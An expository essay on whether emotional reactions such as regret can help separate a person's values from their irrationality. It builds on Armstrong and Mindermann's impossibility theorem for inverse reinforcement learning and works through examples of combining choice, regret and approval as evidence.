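# Can emotional reactions separate a person's values from their irrationality?

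## Planners, rewards and why behaviour does not separate them

Preference inference means working out what a person values from what they do. Economists do it when they infer a shopper's tastes from a receipt. Machine learning researchers do it through inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm takes in behaviour and returns a reward function, a numerical statement of what the agent values. Both groups have to account for mistakes, because a person who fails to get what they want can behave the same way as someone who wanted something else. One suggestion is to look at feelings as well as actions, especially regret, the painful feeling that another choice or outcome would have been better. Whether this helps depends on what information is missing from behaviour.

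A man has a ticket for the 8:15 train on Sunday to the town where his mother lives. The walk to the station takes fifteen minutes, but he leaves home at 8:05 and misses the train. He may have wanted to catch it and be bad at judging how long the walk takes, or he may have wanted to miss it and timed his departure well. These explanations give him opposite goals, but both fit his behaviour exactly.

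Watching him for longer would not settle whether he misjudged the walk. If he catches the 7:50 to work every weekday, he can evidently tell the time, but this counts against a misjudged walk on Sunday only if we assume that his weekday competence carries over. No record of his departures can establish that assumption. He may hurry to work out of habit and never have had to think about the walk.

### The formal problem

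Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) state the general form of this difficulty in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They did the work at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thinking of AI systems that would learn human values by watching humans.

The setting is a world of separate states. In each state the person picks one of finitely many actions, and the world moves to a new state with some probability. A policy π is a function from states to actions, so it describes what the person does in every situation. A reward function R gives each combination of state and action a number between −1 and 1. The planner p is the process, rational or not, that turns a reward function into a policy, and it includes all of the person's skill, forgetfulness and bias. A planner and a reward function form a compatible pair when p(R) = π, meaning that the planner,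 given that reward function, produces exactly the observed behaviour.

They then grant the observer complete knowledge of π, which no real observer has. The observer knows what the man would do on every possible Sunday, and also what he would answer if his mother rang to ask why he was late, since answering is behaviour too. Watching him further would add nothing. The remaining task is to split π into a p and an R.

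Theorem 1 of the paper is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives, so that p(R) = π for every R. The second half of the theorem, that any planner able to produce π does so for some reward function, is true by definition. Behaviour therefore puts no restriction on the reward function and hardly any on the planner.

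Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial, but the result matters because it differs from ambiguities already known in the field. Doubling all rewards, or adding a constant to them, does not change the best course of action, and this ambiguity is harmless because the ranking of outcomes stays the same. Other ambiguities disappear once the observer has seen a rational agent in enough different environments. The ambiguity that comes from irrationality remains however many environments the observer sees, and the reward functions that fit the behaviour can disagree about everything.

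The two readings of the man and his train also have a structure that Theorem 1 does not mention: they are mirror images. Such a mirror image always exists. For any planner p, define a planner −p by the rule −p(R) = p(−R). Given a goal, −p does whatever p would do for the opposite goal, so if p is skilful, −p is skilfully self-defeating. Now take any compatible pair (p, R) and reverse both parts:

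(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

This is planner–reward symmetry. It means that everything a man does can be described as a failure to get what he wants. If he gets to work on time every weekday and takes his toast out before it burns, he can be described as wanting to be late and wanting burnt toast, and failing at both. Nobody would believe this description, but it is hard to justify rejecting it, because it fits his behaviour exactly as well as the ordinary one.

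### Why simplicity does not pick the right pair

The reversed man seems a needlessly complicated explanation, and by Occam's razor we should prefer simple ones. Elsewhere in learning theory, favouring simple hypotheses is the standard way to get around results like Theorem 1, known as No Free Lunch theorems, and it usually works. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that it does not solve the problem here.

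They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. Then they exhibit three degenerate pairs, pairs that fit all behaviour and say nothing sensible about values:

- The pair (pπ, 0) joins a reward of zero everywhere to an indifferent planner, which outputs π for any reward function whatever. On this account the man values nothing and simply does what he does.
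- The pair (pg, Rπ) uses a greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Rπ gives 1 to the action that π prescribes and 0 to the rest. Here the man wanted to leave at precisely 8:05, and every other thing he has ever done was also precisely what he wanted.
- The pair (−pg, −Rπ) reverses the greedy one. The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and whatever the man does is what he least wants to do.

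These pairs are simple because short programs can build them from the simplest compatible pair. One short program can apply that pair's planner to its reward function to obtain π, and another can turn π into any of the degenerate pairs. Each degenerate pair is therefore longer than the simplest pair by at most a constant, the length of the added code. Reversing (p, R) to get (−p, −R) adds only two minus signs, so the two have nearly the same complexity whatever p and R are.

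All this holds for programming languages in which such operations are short. The claim is false in a language contrived so that the sensible pair has the code "0" and everything else takes a million digits. The paper excludes such languages by stipulating a "reasonable" one, but what counts as reasonable is an old open question. Other definitions of simplicity do not solve the problem either. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not change the result for (pπ, 0), which takes about as long to run as π. The same is true of the two greedy pairs if planners can read a reward function's source code. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward function alone, does not help because each degenerate pair has one part that is almost empty. Requiring the planner and reward function to share the complexity excludes the three pairs above but allows hybrids, which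 use the indifferent recipe in some states and the greedy one in others.

On the argument so far, the degenerate pairs are close to the bottom of the scale. Armstrong and Mindermann also need the sensible pair to be well above them, which they offer as a conjecture with mostly qualitative support. A sensible pair has to specify the size of every bias in every situation. In an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers shifted what they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner has to contain figures like these and label them as errors. The degenerate pairs contain no such labels, because under each of them the person either never errs or always errs.

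The argument's other main support is disagreement among people judging the same behaviour. Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a pair of gambles on which common choices break a standard axiom of rational choice. Participants did not agree on which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If people divide the same behaviour differently into aims and errors, the division seems to contain information that the behaviour lacks.

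### A reply: Occam's razor may be enough

That conjecture matters because, if simplicity alone picked out the right planner and reward, an observer with enough data and computing power could explain the man on the platform without using the emotion on his face. According to one reply to the paper, simplicity may well be enough.

Its best argument is that the sensible pair might still be the simplest. The proof shows that the degenerate pairs lie within a constant of the minimum, but it does not establish which pair is at the minimum. Suppose that human behaviour really does come from something like wants and a flawed planner, and that the shortest program for π computes the sensible p and applies it to the sensible R. Then every degenerate pair contains the sensible pair, because a degenerate pair needs π and this is the shortest way to get π. The degenerate pairs are therefore slightly longer,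 and a search through programs in order of length reaches the sensible one first. The intricacy of human biases does not answer this argument, because it shows up in behaviour and any program for π has to include it.

The reply supports this with an analogy from physics. Physicists split the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions, and the same trick works there, with an empty void as the initial state and a single law that this exact history happens. Few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics, so an argument that would also rule it out there seems to prove too much.

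The paper can answer little about the conjecture. As the reply says, intricacy by itself is irrelevant. The disagreement among judges is better evidence because it bears on what must be added once π is known, but it falls well short of showing that the shortest program for human behaviour contains no sensible pair, so that part of the argument remains open.

The paper's case is much stronger on the symmetry. Even if the sensible pair is the shortest of all, the reversed pair is only two minus signs longer. That difference could still matter under the usual prior, where each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so ten extra bits would mean odds of about a thousand to one. But these odds depend on notation. In a language whose basic vocabulary is losses and minimisation, the reversed pair can be written without the minus signs and the odds reverse, yet a conclusion about whether a man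 wanted to see his mother should not depend on the conventions of a programming language.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an essay that follows up the paper, argues that choosing between equivalent theories matters more for preferences than for physics. Two physical theories that agree on every prediction for ever can be used interchangeably, so it hardly matters which is simpler. But anyone who wants to help the man has to decide whether to hold the train, and that depends on which preferences they attribute to him. This answer is incomplete, because people also use physical laws to work out what would have happened under other conditions, and there a degenerate law gives absurd results. Physicists can, however, run an experiment under those other conditions, whereas the man's preferences remain ambiguous even though his policy already includes everything he would do under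 any conditions.

*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* quotes a related point from a commenter, Veedrac. Even if simplicity cannot separate (p, R) from (−p, −R) as abstract functions, it might separate a physical person who competently seeks a good outcome from one who "nega-competently" seeks a bad one. Armstrong answers that having a preference is a stance an observer takes towards an agent for some purpose, rather than a fact about the agent. It feels like a fact because humans take much the same stance towards one another. The impossibility result does not depend on this large philosophical claim. Someone who thinks that wants are real states of the brain can accept that they cannot be inferred from π and look for them in the brain instead.

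### Normative assumptions

To infer values from behaviour, an observer needs a normative assumption, which favours one compatible pair over another and cannot be deduced from observation. One such assumption is "His competence on weekdays carries over to Sundays". Another is "People do better than chance at getting what they want", which rules out the thoroughly reversed man. This second assumption does little to explain the man on the platform, because he does better than chance in at least two of the compatible pairs. In one he is sensible on weekdays and hopeless on Sundays, and in the other he is sensible every day and does not want to visit his mother.

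Working systems for inverse reinforcement learning make such assumptions too. A common one is noisy rationality, which assumes that the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value, so that errors are random and large errors are rare. It fails when people repeatedly err in the same direction. If the man misjudges the walk every Sunday, an algorithm that assumes noisy rationality will infer that he likes missing trains. Other researchers have looked for assumptions under which an algorithm can learn the planner from data, and Armstrong has proposed regret as a normative assumption.

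Armstrong and Mindermann present their result as an instance of Hume's is–ought gap. David Hume argued that statements about what is the case can't establish what ought to be without a further premise connecting the two. Here, behaviour is the "is", the reward function is the "ought", and the connecting premise is a view about planners. They also put the result in terms of probability. Calculating how likely a policy is, given a reward function, requires averaging over planners, and that average is undefined without a probability for each planner.

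The comparison with Hume fits the logic better than the subject matter, because Hume was writing about morality, while what a man wants from his Sunday looks like an ordinary question about him. Armstrong views preferences as a stance, so he would presumably accept the comparison in full. Others can accept the more modest point that a premise is missing and that more observations of the same kind will not provide it.

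Armstrong and Mindermann use a hand of poker to consider whether looking inside an agent would separate its planner from its reward. Alice holds two kings, which give her a full house with the cards on the table. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, but he has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want money and have worked out the odds from the cards. Or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win big, and have judged from his manner that he holds the tens. The two reward functions are exact negatives of each other in this hand, and she is rational under either reading. An observer who could read her algorithm could tell which reading is right, provided that the variable labelled as her chance of winning really represents that chance. If the algorithm estimates the chance from the cards and calls when it is above one half, she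 wants the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below one half, she wants Bob to win. Labels in a program may be trustworthy, but a brain has none, and whoever assigns them is again making a normative assumption.

The theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, yet people often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions which go beyond simplicity and which they did not learn from observation. That inference is reasonable, but agreement does not show that the assumptions are right.

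### Two meanings of regret

The word "regret" has two unrelated uses in this literature. One is the feeling. The other is a quantity in machine learning, always called "regret in the technical sense" here. For a policy π, a reward function R and a state s,

Reg(π, R)(s) = V\*(s) − Vπ(s),

where V\*(s) is the total reward, as R counts it, that the best possible policy would expect to collect from s onwards, and Vπ(s) is what π expects to collect. It measures how far behaviour falls short of the best.

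The feeling of regret and the technical quantity can differ completely. A man who takes an excellent bet and loses may feel wretched, though his technical regret is zero. Someone who never learns that he could have had a lift to the station feels no regret, even though his technical regret is large. More importantly, nobody can compute technical regret without first choosing an R. A man who leaves for the train at 8:05 has technical regret if he wanted to catch it, but none if he wanted to miss it. The quantity therefore cannot be evidence about which R is his, whereas the feeling is at least something other people can observe.

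Armstrong and Mindermann use regret, in the technical sense, to express how badly a helper can do when it doesn't know R. They draw on a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever policy a helper follows, some reward function gives that policy at least half of the largest regret that any policy could incur under any reward function. Since behaviour excludes no reward function, a helper with no normative assumption cannot rule out high regret by hedging. Armstrong and Mindermann also use regret to describe manipulation. Suppose an advertisement changes what a person buys. In one compatible pair, the person is still rational and now wants the product. In another, the person's wants are unchanged but the advertisement has impaired the planner, so the purchase carries high regret. They describe this second case as the advertiser overriding the person's reward function.

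The most likely source of confusion is the "regret preference model" in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022). AI systems are commonly trained by showing people two short stretches of behaviour, asking which they prefer, and using an algorithm to find a reward function that would explain the answers. Most such algorithms are based on the assumption that people favour the stretch with the larger sum of rewards. Knox and colleagues assume instead that people favour the stretch with less regret in the technical sense, which is the sum of how much each action lowers the return that was still achievable. The probability of preferring the first stretch is then a logistic function of the second stretch's regret minus the first's.

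They illustrate the difference with two clips of a speeding car. In one, the car is heading for a brick wall but has not hit it yet; in the other, it escapes a crash with a scrape. The clip in which the crash is still to come has the higher sum of rewards, because only the scrape has been penalised so far. The escape has the lower regret in the technical sense, and most viewers would prefer it. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with numbers. Every step on a grid has a reward of −1, and each clip shows two steps, so both sums are −2. The clip with the best available moves has a regret of 0. The other has a regret of 4, because each of its moves wastes a step and adds another to the way back. Neither the person comparing the clips nor anyone in them needs to feel regret as an emotion.

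The 2022 paper also proves that, given infinitely many comparisons that follow the regret preference model, an algorithm can recover a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. This is consistent with Theorem 1, because the proof assumes a fixed rule by which a reward function produces preferences, and such a rule is itself a normative assumption. Knox and colleagues offer evidence for their rule from a grid world, where it predicted people's comparisons better than the sum of rewards did. They could run that test because they already knew the true reward function.

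## What observing emotional reactions changes in the mathematics

Suppose the man who missed the 8:15 train grimaces as it pulls out of the station. Most people who saw his face would conclude that he had wanted to catch it. Armstrong and Mindermann don't represent emotions separately in their formalism, but their theorem can be extended to emotions in a few lines of algebra. How much we can infer from the grimace depends on where it enters the algebra.

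### Reactions as more actions

The easiest way to include an emotional reaction is to treat it as part of the action. Each action then combines what the man does with what his face does, so he can stand on the platform and either grimace or smile. The grimace depends on what has just happened, but Armstrong and Mindermann allow for this by letting a state include the whole history. Their theorem that, for any reward function and any policy, some planner leads from one to the other therefore applies unchanged. One planner maps a wish to see his mother to a late departure and a grimace. Another maps a wish to avoid her to the same behaviour, perhaps because he is keeping up appearances in front of the other passengers.

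A grimace counts as an action in the theorem even though the person doesn't decide to make it, because a planner can include reflexes as well as plans.

Researchers already treat other kinds of feedback as actions. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) covers six kinds, including ratings, corrections and demonstrations, and models each as a choice that a person optimises. A "grounding function" translates the choice into stretches of behaviour. A correction, for example, stands for the original stretch plus the person's change to it. This approach relies heavily on the assumption that the person's planner optimises these choices.

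### A separate reaction model

People who take the grimace as evidence probably think that it comes from what the man wants and does not depend on his poor judgement of walking times. To represent this, let π describe only his actions, and let a second function, ε, give his emotional reaction in each state. A reaction model e maps the reward function R to ε, just as the planner p maps R to π. The triple (p, e, R) is compatible if p(R) = π and e(R) = ε.

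Now define −e in the same way as −p, by the rule −e(R) = e(−R). Reversing all three parts gives

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π and (−e)(−R) = e(R) = ε.

So (p, e, R) and (−p, −e, −R) predict the same choices and the same reactions. In the reversed account, the man wanted to miss the train, missed it, and grimaced at his success. On weekdays he tries to be late for work, fails, and looks pleased. This account describes an even stranger person than one who only fails at everything, but it fits every observation of the man's face and movements. The simplicity argument barely changes, since the reversed triple needs three minus signs and the reversed pair needed two.

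The rest of the original theorem also still holds. Any reward function forms a compatible triple with the indifferent planner and an equally indifferent reaction model that always returns ε. If the reward is zero everywhere, the man's grimaces don't reflect any preference.

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) treats each piece of feedback as confining the true reward function to a "feasible set". Several pieces together confine it to the functions that belong to all of the sets, so more feedback can narrow the possibilities but never widen them. However, each set comes from a stated rule connecting the feedback to the reward. If the reaction model could be anything, the feasible set for a grimace contains every reward function, and adding the grimace to the other evidence rules out none of them.

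### What follows from fixing the direction

Suppose that regret becomes more likely the further an outcome falls short of the alternative. This assumption doesn't have to specify how much more likely, and it ignores the effect of the man's expectations. It still rules out −e, under which regret becomes less likely as the shortfall grows, and therefore the reversed triple. It also rules out zero reward if the man regrets some outcomes more than others, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every shortfall zero.

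If he regrets missing trains more than catching them, then he valued catching the 8:15 more than missing it, and leaving at 8:05 was a mistake. We can draw this conclusion about his planner from an assumption only about his feelings, because the planner and the reaction model both start from the same R. The main benefit of a separate emotional channel is that an observer can replace an assumption about how well people choose with one about how they feel afterwards, which may be easier to defend.

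The link between emotional reactions and reward remains a normative assumption. Observing more grimaces can't establish it, because the reversed triple predicts all of them too. Calibrating on tasks with known rewards would help, and *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes studies that fit models of people's behaviour on such tasks, but somebody has to know the rewards first.

Even when the direction of e is settled, several things remain unknown, including scale. If we assume only that regret grows with the shortfall, we learn how he ranks the outcomes he reacts to, but not how much more he values one than another. A precise formula for e would give those differences, but only multiplied by his sensitivity, so a placid man who has lost a lot may grimace as often as a touchy man who has lost little.

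There is also an ambiguity about timing, which exists even for an observer who knows the planner exactly. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the standard result: behaviour identifies a reward function only up to a "potential", an arbitrary function Φ of the state. If we add

Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)]

to the reward in state s, where γ is the discount on future rewards and s′ is the next state, the person's policy does not change. He receives Φ(s) now and in effect pays back what he will receive in the next state, so rewards move earlier or later without making any option more attractive than another. Whether regret resolves this depends on what he regrets. If he compares everything that would follow from one option with everything that would follow from another, Φ(s) is part of both totals and cancels. If he reacts to each moment's reward as it arrives, his reactions do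 carry information about Φ. An observer who wants to use them has to decide which of these e describes.

Watching several people can also remove the timing ambiguity. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) considers two experts who share a reward function but act in different environments or discount the future differently. It gives an exact condition on the environments for recovering the reward function up to a constant. However, the result assumes that each expert is known to maximise reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour. Without that assumption, extra environments do not remove the reversal.

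Rolland and colleagues also prove a negative result that makes emotions look more useful. If the state includes something that changes regardless of what anyone does, such as the weather, then observing any number of experts can't identify the reward function, even up to a constant. A man's choices can show whether he prefers walking in the sun to sitting in it, but not how much he likes the sun to shine, because he never gets to choose the weather. His facial expression might show how much he likes it. Once the direction of e is settled, reactions can carry information about parts of the reward function that choices can't reveal even in principle.

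Reactions also leave gaps in the evidence about a person's values. The man will never react to what becomes of his savings after his death, though he may care about it a great deal. Types of feedback with different gaps can fill in what the others miss. *MAVRL* (2026) illustrates this with more ordinary kinds of feedback in a small grid world. Demonstrations gave confident estimates along the expert's path but left large regions undetermined. Ratings reliably identified the goal but revealed little about its surroundings, while "stop" signals marked the bad regions without indicating where to go instead. All the types together, including pairwise comparisons, recovered the true reward function closely.

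Finally, we still don't know how the planner p would behave under other rewards, because the man has one reward function and we only see what p does with that one. He might have left at 8:05 whatever he wanted. This doesn't matter to a friend who just wants to get him to his mother's, but it does matter to anyone trying to predict when he would leave after a quarrel with her, which could change what he wants.

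### A worked example with two channels

An example with invented figures shows how much two channels can establish. Let A be a Sunday at his mother's and B a Sunday at home, and let D = R(A) − R(B), which is positive if the visit is worth more to him. When he decides for himself, he chooses A with probability σ(βD), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at x = 0. The number β measures how strongly his choices follow his values, and it is negative if he tends to choose what is worse for him.

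On other Sundays he flips a coin to decide whether to go to his mother's, so his planning doesn't affect whether he goes. When the coin toss results in a visit, he regrets it with probability σ(−κD). The number κ has the same role for regret as β has for choice, and it is positive if he tends to regret what is worse for him.

Say that he chooses the visit 80% of the time and regrets it 30% of the time. Inverting the logistic function gives

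βD = ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.386 and κD = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.847.

Dividing one by the other removes D and leaves β/κ ≈ 1.64. So his choices and regrets point the same way, and his choices are about 1.64 times as sensitive as his regrets to what is at stake. This rules out some possibilities that his choices alone would allow, such as that he chooses well but regrets the wrong things.

But it doesn't give the sign of D. If D = 1, then β = 1.386 and κ = 0.847, and he likes the visits, usually chooses them and seldom regrets them. If D = −1, both sensitivities are negative. He then dislikes the visits but usually chooses them, and he seldom regrets them because he tends to regret the things that are good for him. Both versions predict 80% and 30% exactly. The size of D is also undetermined, because D = 10 with sensitivities a tenth as large fits equally well.

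If we assume that κ is positive, D must be positive, and then so must β. Assuming that β is positive would also settle the sign of D. When the channels agree, it doesn't matter which one an observer assumes.

The signs of β and κ matter very much when his choices and his regret conflict. Suppose that he regrets 70% of the visits. Then κD ≈ −0.847 and the ratio is −1.64. The percentages fit two explanations equally well. Either the visits are good for him and his regret is misleading, or they are bad for him and his choices are misleading. Someone who concludes that he would rather stay at home has assumed that κ is positive, and someone who dismisses the regret because he keeps going back has assumed that β is positive.

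The formula for regret also implies that a man who is indifferent between A and B regrets the outcome half the time, which seems far too often. An observer can avoid this by also recording regret on the Sundays when the coin keeps him at home. Suppose he regrets 10% of the visits and 25% of the Sundays at home. The log-odds are −2.20 and −1.10. Their midpoint, −1.65, is his baseline tendency to feel regret, and half the gap, 0.55, is κD. A regret rate well below one half is therefore compatible with a preference for either option, and the useful quantity is the difference between the two rates. This correction works if his baseline is the same after both outcomes.

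### Weighing channels that conflict

We can simplify the model further to weigh a conflict between his choice and his regret. On each Sunday, either A or B is better for him, and each channel gives a reading for one of them. A channel's accuracy is the probability that its reading is right. Suppose his choices have an accuracy of 0.7 and his regret has an accuracy of 0.9. Suppose also that A and B are equally likely to be better before we see either reading (an even prior), and that the errors are independent, so learning that his choice was wrong on some Sunday doesn't change the chance that his regret was wrong too.

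One Sunday he visits his mother and regrets it. If staying home was better, his choice was wrong and his regret was right, which has probability 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. If visiting was better, his choice was right and his regret was wrong, which has probability 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. The probability that staying home was better is therefore 0.27/0.34, or about 79%.

The general rule gives each channel with accuracy a the weight ln(a/(1 − a)), adds the weights of the channels that favour A, and subtracts the weights of those that favour B. Here, choices have a weight of 0.85 and regret has a weight of 2.20. A prior that favours one option adds a term to the sum. A channel at chance has a weight of zero, and one below chance has a negative weight, so its reading counts in favour of the opposite option. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013)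 gives a version of this weighted vote for channels whose two kinds of error have different rates.

The rule is only as reliable as the accuracies put into it, and we can't work those out from the record of the two channels. With an even prior and errors that are equally common in both directions, the only useful number in the record is the share of Sundays on which the readings agree. In the example this is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66%. Accuracies of 0.3 and 0.1, both below chance, give the same sum. But the reversal then occurs again, and the same conflict favours the visit, still at about 79%.

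There is a less exotic problem too. Accuracies of 0.9 for choices and 0.7 for regret also predict 66% agreement, and they too make a conflict favour his choice at 79%. To see everything that fits, write c = 2a − 1, so that c is 1 for a perfect channel, 0 for one at chance and −1 for one that is always wrong. If two channels agree at a rate g, then

2g − 1 = c₁c₂.

For 66% agreement, the product is 0.32. If we assume that both channels beat chance, his choices could be anywhere from 66% accurate (if his regret is always accurate) to 100% accurate (if his regret is 66% accurate). This assumption rules out the reversal, but we still can't tell whether to believe the choice or the regret. We would need other evidence to let regret overrule choices on grounds of accuracy.

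### Adding a third channel

A third channel can be that evidence. Suppose that on a quiet evening in the middle of the week, the man also says whether he approves of how he spent the Sunday, and that this approval has an accuracy of 0.8. Over many Sundays an observer finds the following rates of agreement:

| Channels compared | Agreement g | 2g − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice and regret | 66% | 0.32 |
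| Choice and approval | 62% | 0.24 |
| Regret and approval | 74% | 0.48 |

Each number in the last column is the product of two values of c. Multiplying the first two rows and dividing by the third leaves only the value for choice:

c² = (0.32 × 0.24)/0.48 = 0.16, so c = 0.4 or c = −0.4.

The positive root, 0.4, gives choice an accuracy of 0.7. Dividing 0.32 and 0.24 by 0.4 gives 0.8 for regret and 0.6 for approval, which are accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8. The observer has recovered all three accuracies without learning which option was better on any Sunday. The negative root gives accuracies of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2. Two channels left a range of possible solutions, but adding the third leaves only these two, and each accuracy in one is 1 minus the corresponding accuracy in the other.

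The weights can now settle conflicts between signals, up to that reversal. When regret conflicts with choice alone, the result is the same as before. If choice and approval both oppose regret, their weights add up to 2.23 against regret's 2.20, so the odds are almost even, with about a 51% probability for the pair. A majority vote would ignore the weights and side with the pair.

Statisticians have studied this problem for decades using latent-class models. A latent class is an unobserved category, such as "home was better", that explains why observations tend to agree. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate individual observers' error rates from patient records when the patients' true conditions are unavailable. The algorithm starts with a guess about each true answer, uses the guesses to estimate each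 observer's error rates, uses those rates to improve the guesses, and repeats.

The usual first guess is the majority opinion, and for the man's Sundays that choice determines which solution the algorithm reaches. If the algorithm starts from the opposite guess, each step mirrors the ordinary run, and it ends with the accuracies reversed and an equally good fit. Starting from the majority opinion therefore assumes that the majority usually does better than chance.

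*Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) gives general conditions under which such estimates are possible, building on a theorem by J. Kruskal. With two observed channels, there is no unique solution. With two classes and three yes-or-no channels, the solution is unique for almost all parameter values "up to label swapping", meaning that exchanging the names of the classes doesn't change any prediction. The result does not require an even prior or equal error rates in both directions.

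Three channels are just enough, by a count that *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) makes for medical tests. Each channel has two unknown error rates, and the share of cases in which A is better is another unknown. Two channels therefore have five unknowns, but a table of their four possible combinations contains only three independent numbers. With three channels, there are seven unknowns and seven independent numbers.

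In the man's case the labels are "the visit was better" and "home was better", and swapping them is another form of the planner–reward symmetry. Most statisticians regard label swapping as a nuisance at worst, because somebody usually knows which label is which, as when three doctors sort patients into two groups and it is known which group is ill. Parisi and colleagues meet the same ambiguity as an undetermined sign in their calculation, and suggest resolving it by assuming that most of the channels are better than random. This is a weaker assumption than that regret in particular is reliable, and it would be enough here, because all three channels are worse than random in the reversed solution.

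The exceptions to "almost all" include cases where one of the three channels is at chance. Kruskal's condition then fails, because that channel carries no information about the class and only two useful channels remain. A channel close to chance satisfies the condition but helps little in practice. If approval had an accuracy of 0.52, it would agree with choice 50.8% of the time and with regret 51.6% of the time. Over a thousand Sundays, chance variation in these rates is about 1.6 percentage points, so the observer could hardly tell them from 50%.

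A second population can supply the missing equations in place of a third channel. Walter and Irwig describe designs that apply two tests to two populations, which gives six unknowns and six independent numbers. For the man, the two populations could be ordinary Sundays and holidays, if the visit is better for him on a larger share of one than of the other. But his choices and his regrets must be exactly as accurate on holidays as on Sundays, which extends to regret the earlier assumption that his weekday competence carries over to the weekend.

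### Errors with a common cause

All these results require the channels' errors to be independent once we know which option was better. For emotions this is the hardest condition to meet. A low mood may produce three wrong readings at once if it leads a man to stay at home, feel no regret, and later tell himself he was right to stay, even if the visit would have done him good. A man who wants to look like a dutiful son may go, hide his regret, and say that he approves. In both cases the channels agree for reasons unrelated to what was better for him, but the calculation counts their agreement as evidence of accuracy.

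The damage can be large. Suppose that choices have an accuracy of 0.9 and regret and approval 0.7 each, but that regret and approval both depend heavily on how he wishes to appear. They therefore agree 90% of the time, rather than the 58% expected if they erred independently. Each agrees with his choices 66% of the time. From these agreement rates, the formula gives choices an accuracy of 0.68, and regret and approval about 0.95 each. When his choice conflicts with both of them, the rule favours regret and approval with more than 99% confidence, even though his choice is right in about 78% of such cases.

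Walter and Irwig warn of this mistake in a real case. Three radiologists read the chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the membrane around the lungs. The second reader found it in 59 men whom both of the others had judged clear, while the other two were alone in finding it in only 23 and 21 men. By the model's estimates, the second reader missed about 36% of true cases, against 24% and 25% for the other two, and had the highest false alarm rate. He may have been the least accurate of the three, or he may have been using different criteria. The figures would fit equally well if the other two readers were making the same mistakes as each other. The same doubt applies to any conclusion that regret is unreliable because it disagrees with a person's other channels.

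Errors can be correlated even without a shared mood or a wish to impress, because some decisions are harder than others. Walter and Irwig make this point about borderline disease. In the logistic model, every channel is close to chance when D is near zero and reliable when D is large. Suppose that half of the man's Sundays are easy, with every channel at 0.95 accuracy, and half are hard, with every channel at 0.55. The average accuracy is 0.75, and two channels with that accuracy and independent errors would agree 62.5% of the time. These channels agree 70.5% of the time, and with three of them the formula would give each an accuracy of 0.82. An observer could reduce the problem by sorting the Sundays by difficulty, but that requires some idea of D.

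With a fourth channel, an observer can test for independence, because there are then fifteen independent numbers from which to estimate nine unknowns. Walter and Irwig caution that the test may have little power to detect a violation, and that a poor fit can have other causes, such as an observer who becomes more sensitive over time. Parisi and colleagues study a more specific failure, in which a group of channels, which they call a cartel, follows some target other than the truth. A single cartel can be recognised from the pattern of agreement between channels, and their method of combining channels still works if the cartel is small enough.

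Nothing guarantees that it is small. Suppose that the man's choices, regrets and statements of approval all follow what his family expects of him. Given that expectation, their errors may well be independent, and the model will then fit perfectly with three channels or with ten. Its estimated accuracies will also be correct, but they will measure how well each channel tracks the family's expectations rather than his values. To discover this, an observer would need a channel that they know those expectations don't influence.

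## Armstrong's proposals: regret taken as true, and emotion as a test of bias

Anyone who wants to use emotions as evidence of values has to assume how the two are related. Stuart Armstrong, one of the two people who proved the impossibility theorem, proposed one such assumption in a 2017 blog post, *Normative assumptions*: "feelings and expressions of regret encode true reward information". People already seem to assume something similar. When a friend says that she regrets taking a job, we usually conclude that she wanted something the job didn't give her. Armstrong tested the idea on an example small enough to solve completely.

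### A sword or an iPhone

A woman has an even chance of receiving a sword (s) or an iPhone (i). Afterwards she says "I'm happy with my gift" (h) or "I'm unhappy with my gift" (~h). Suppose she says she is happy whenever she gets the sword and unhappy whenever she gets the iPhone. She has no influence over which gift arrives, so this is her whole policy.

Armstrong writes her reward function as a sum of four terms:

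R = αR(s − i) + βR(h − ~h) + γR(h − ~h | s) + δR(h − ~h | i).

The constant α is how much more she values getting the sword than getting the iPhone, and it is negative if she prefers the iPhone. The constant β is the extra value of saying "happy" rather than "unhappy", whatever she received. The constant γ is added to β if she has the sword, and δ is added if she has the iPhone. Armstrong treats the two sentences as pure speech acts, noises that she may have reasons to make but that mean nothing in themselves. If he let "unhappy" mean unhappy from the start, he would be assuming what the example is supposed to examine.

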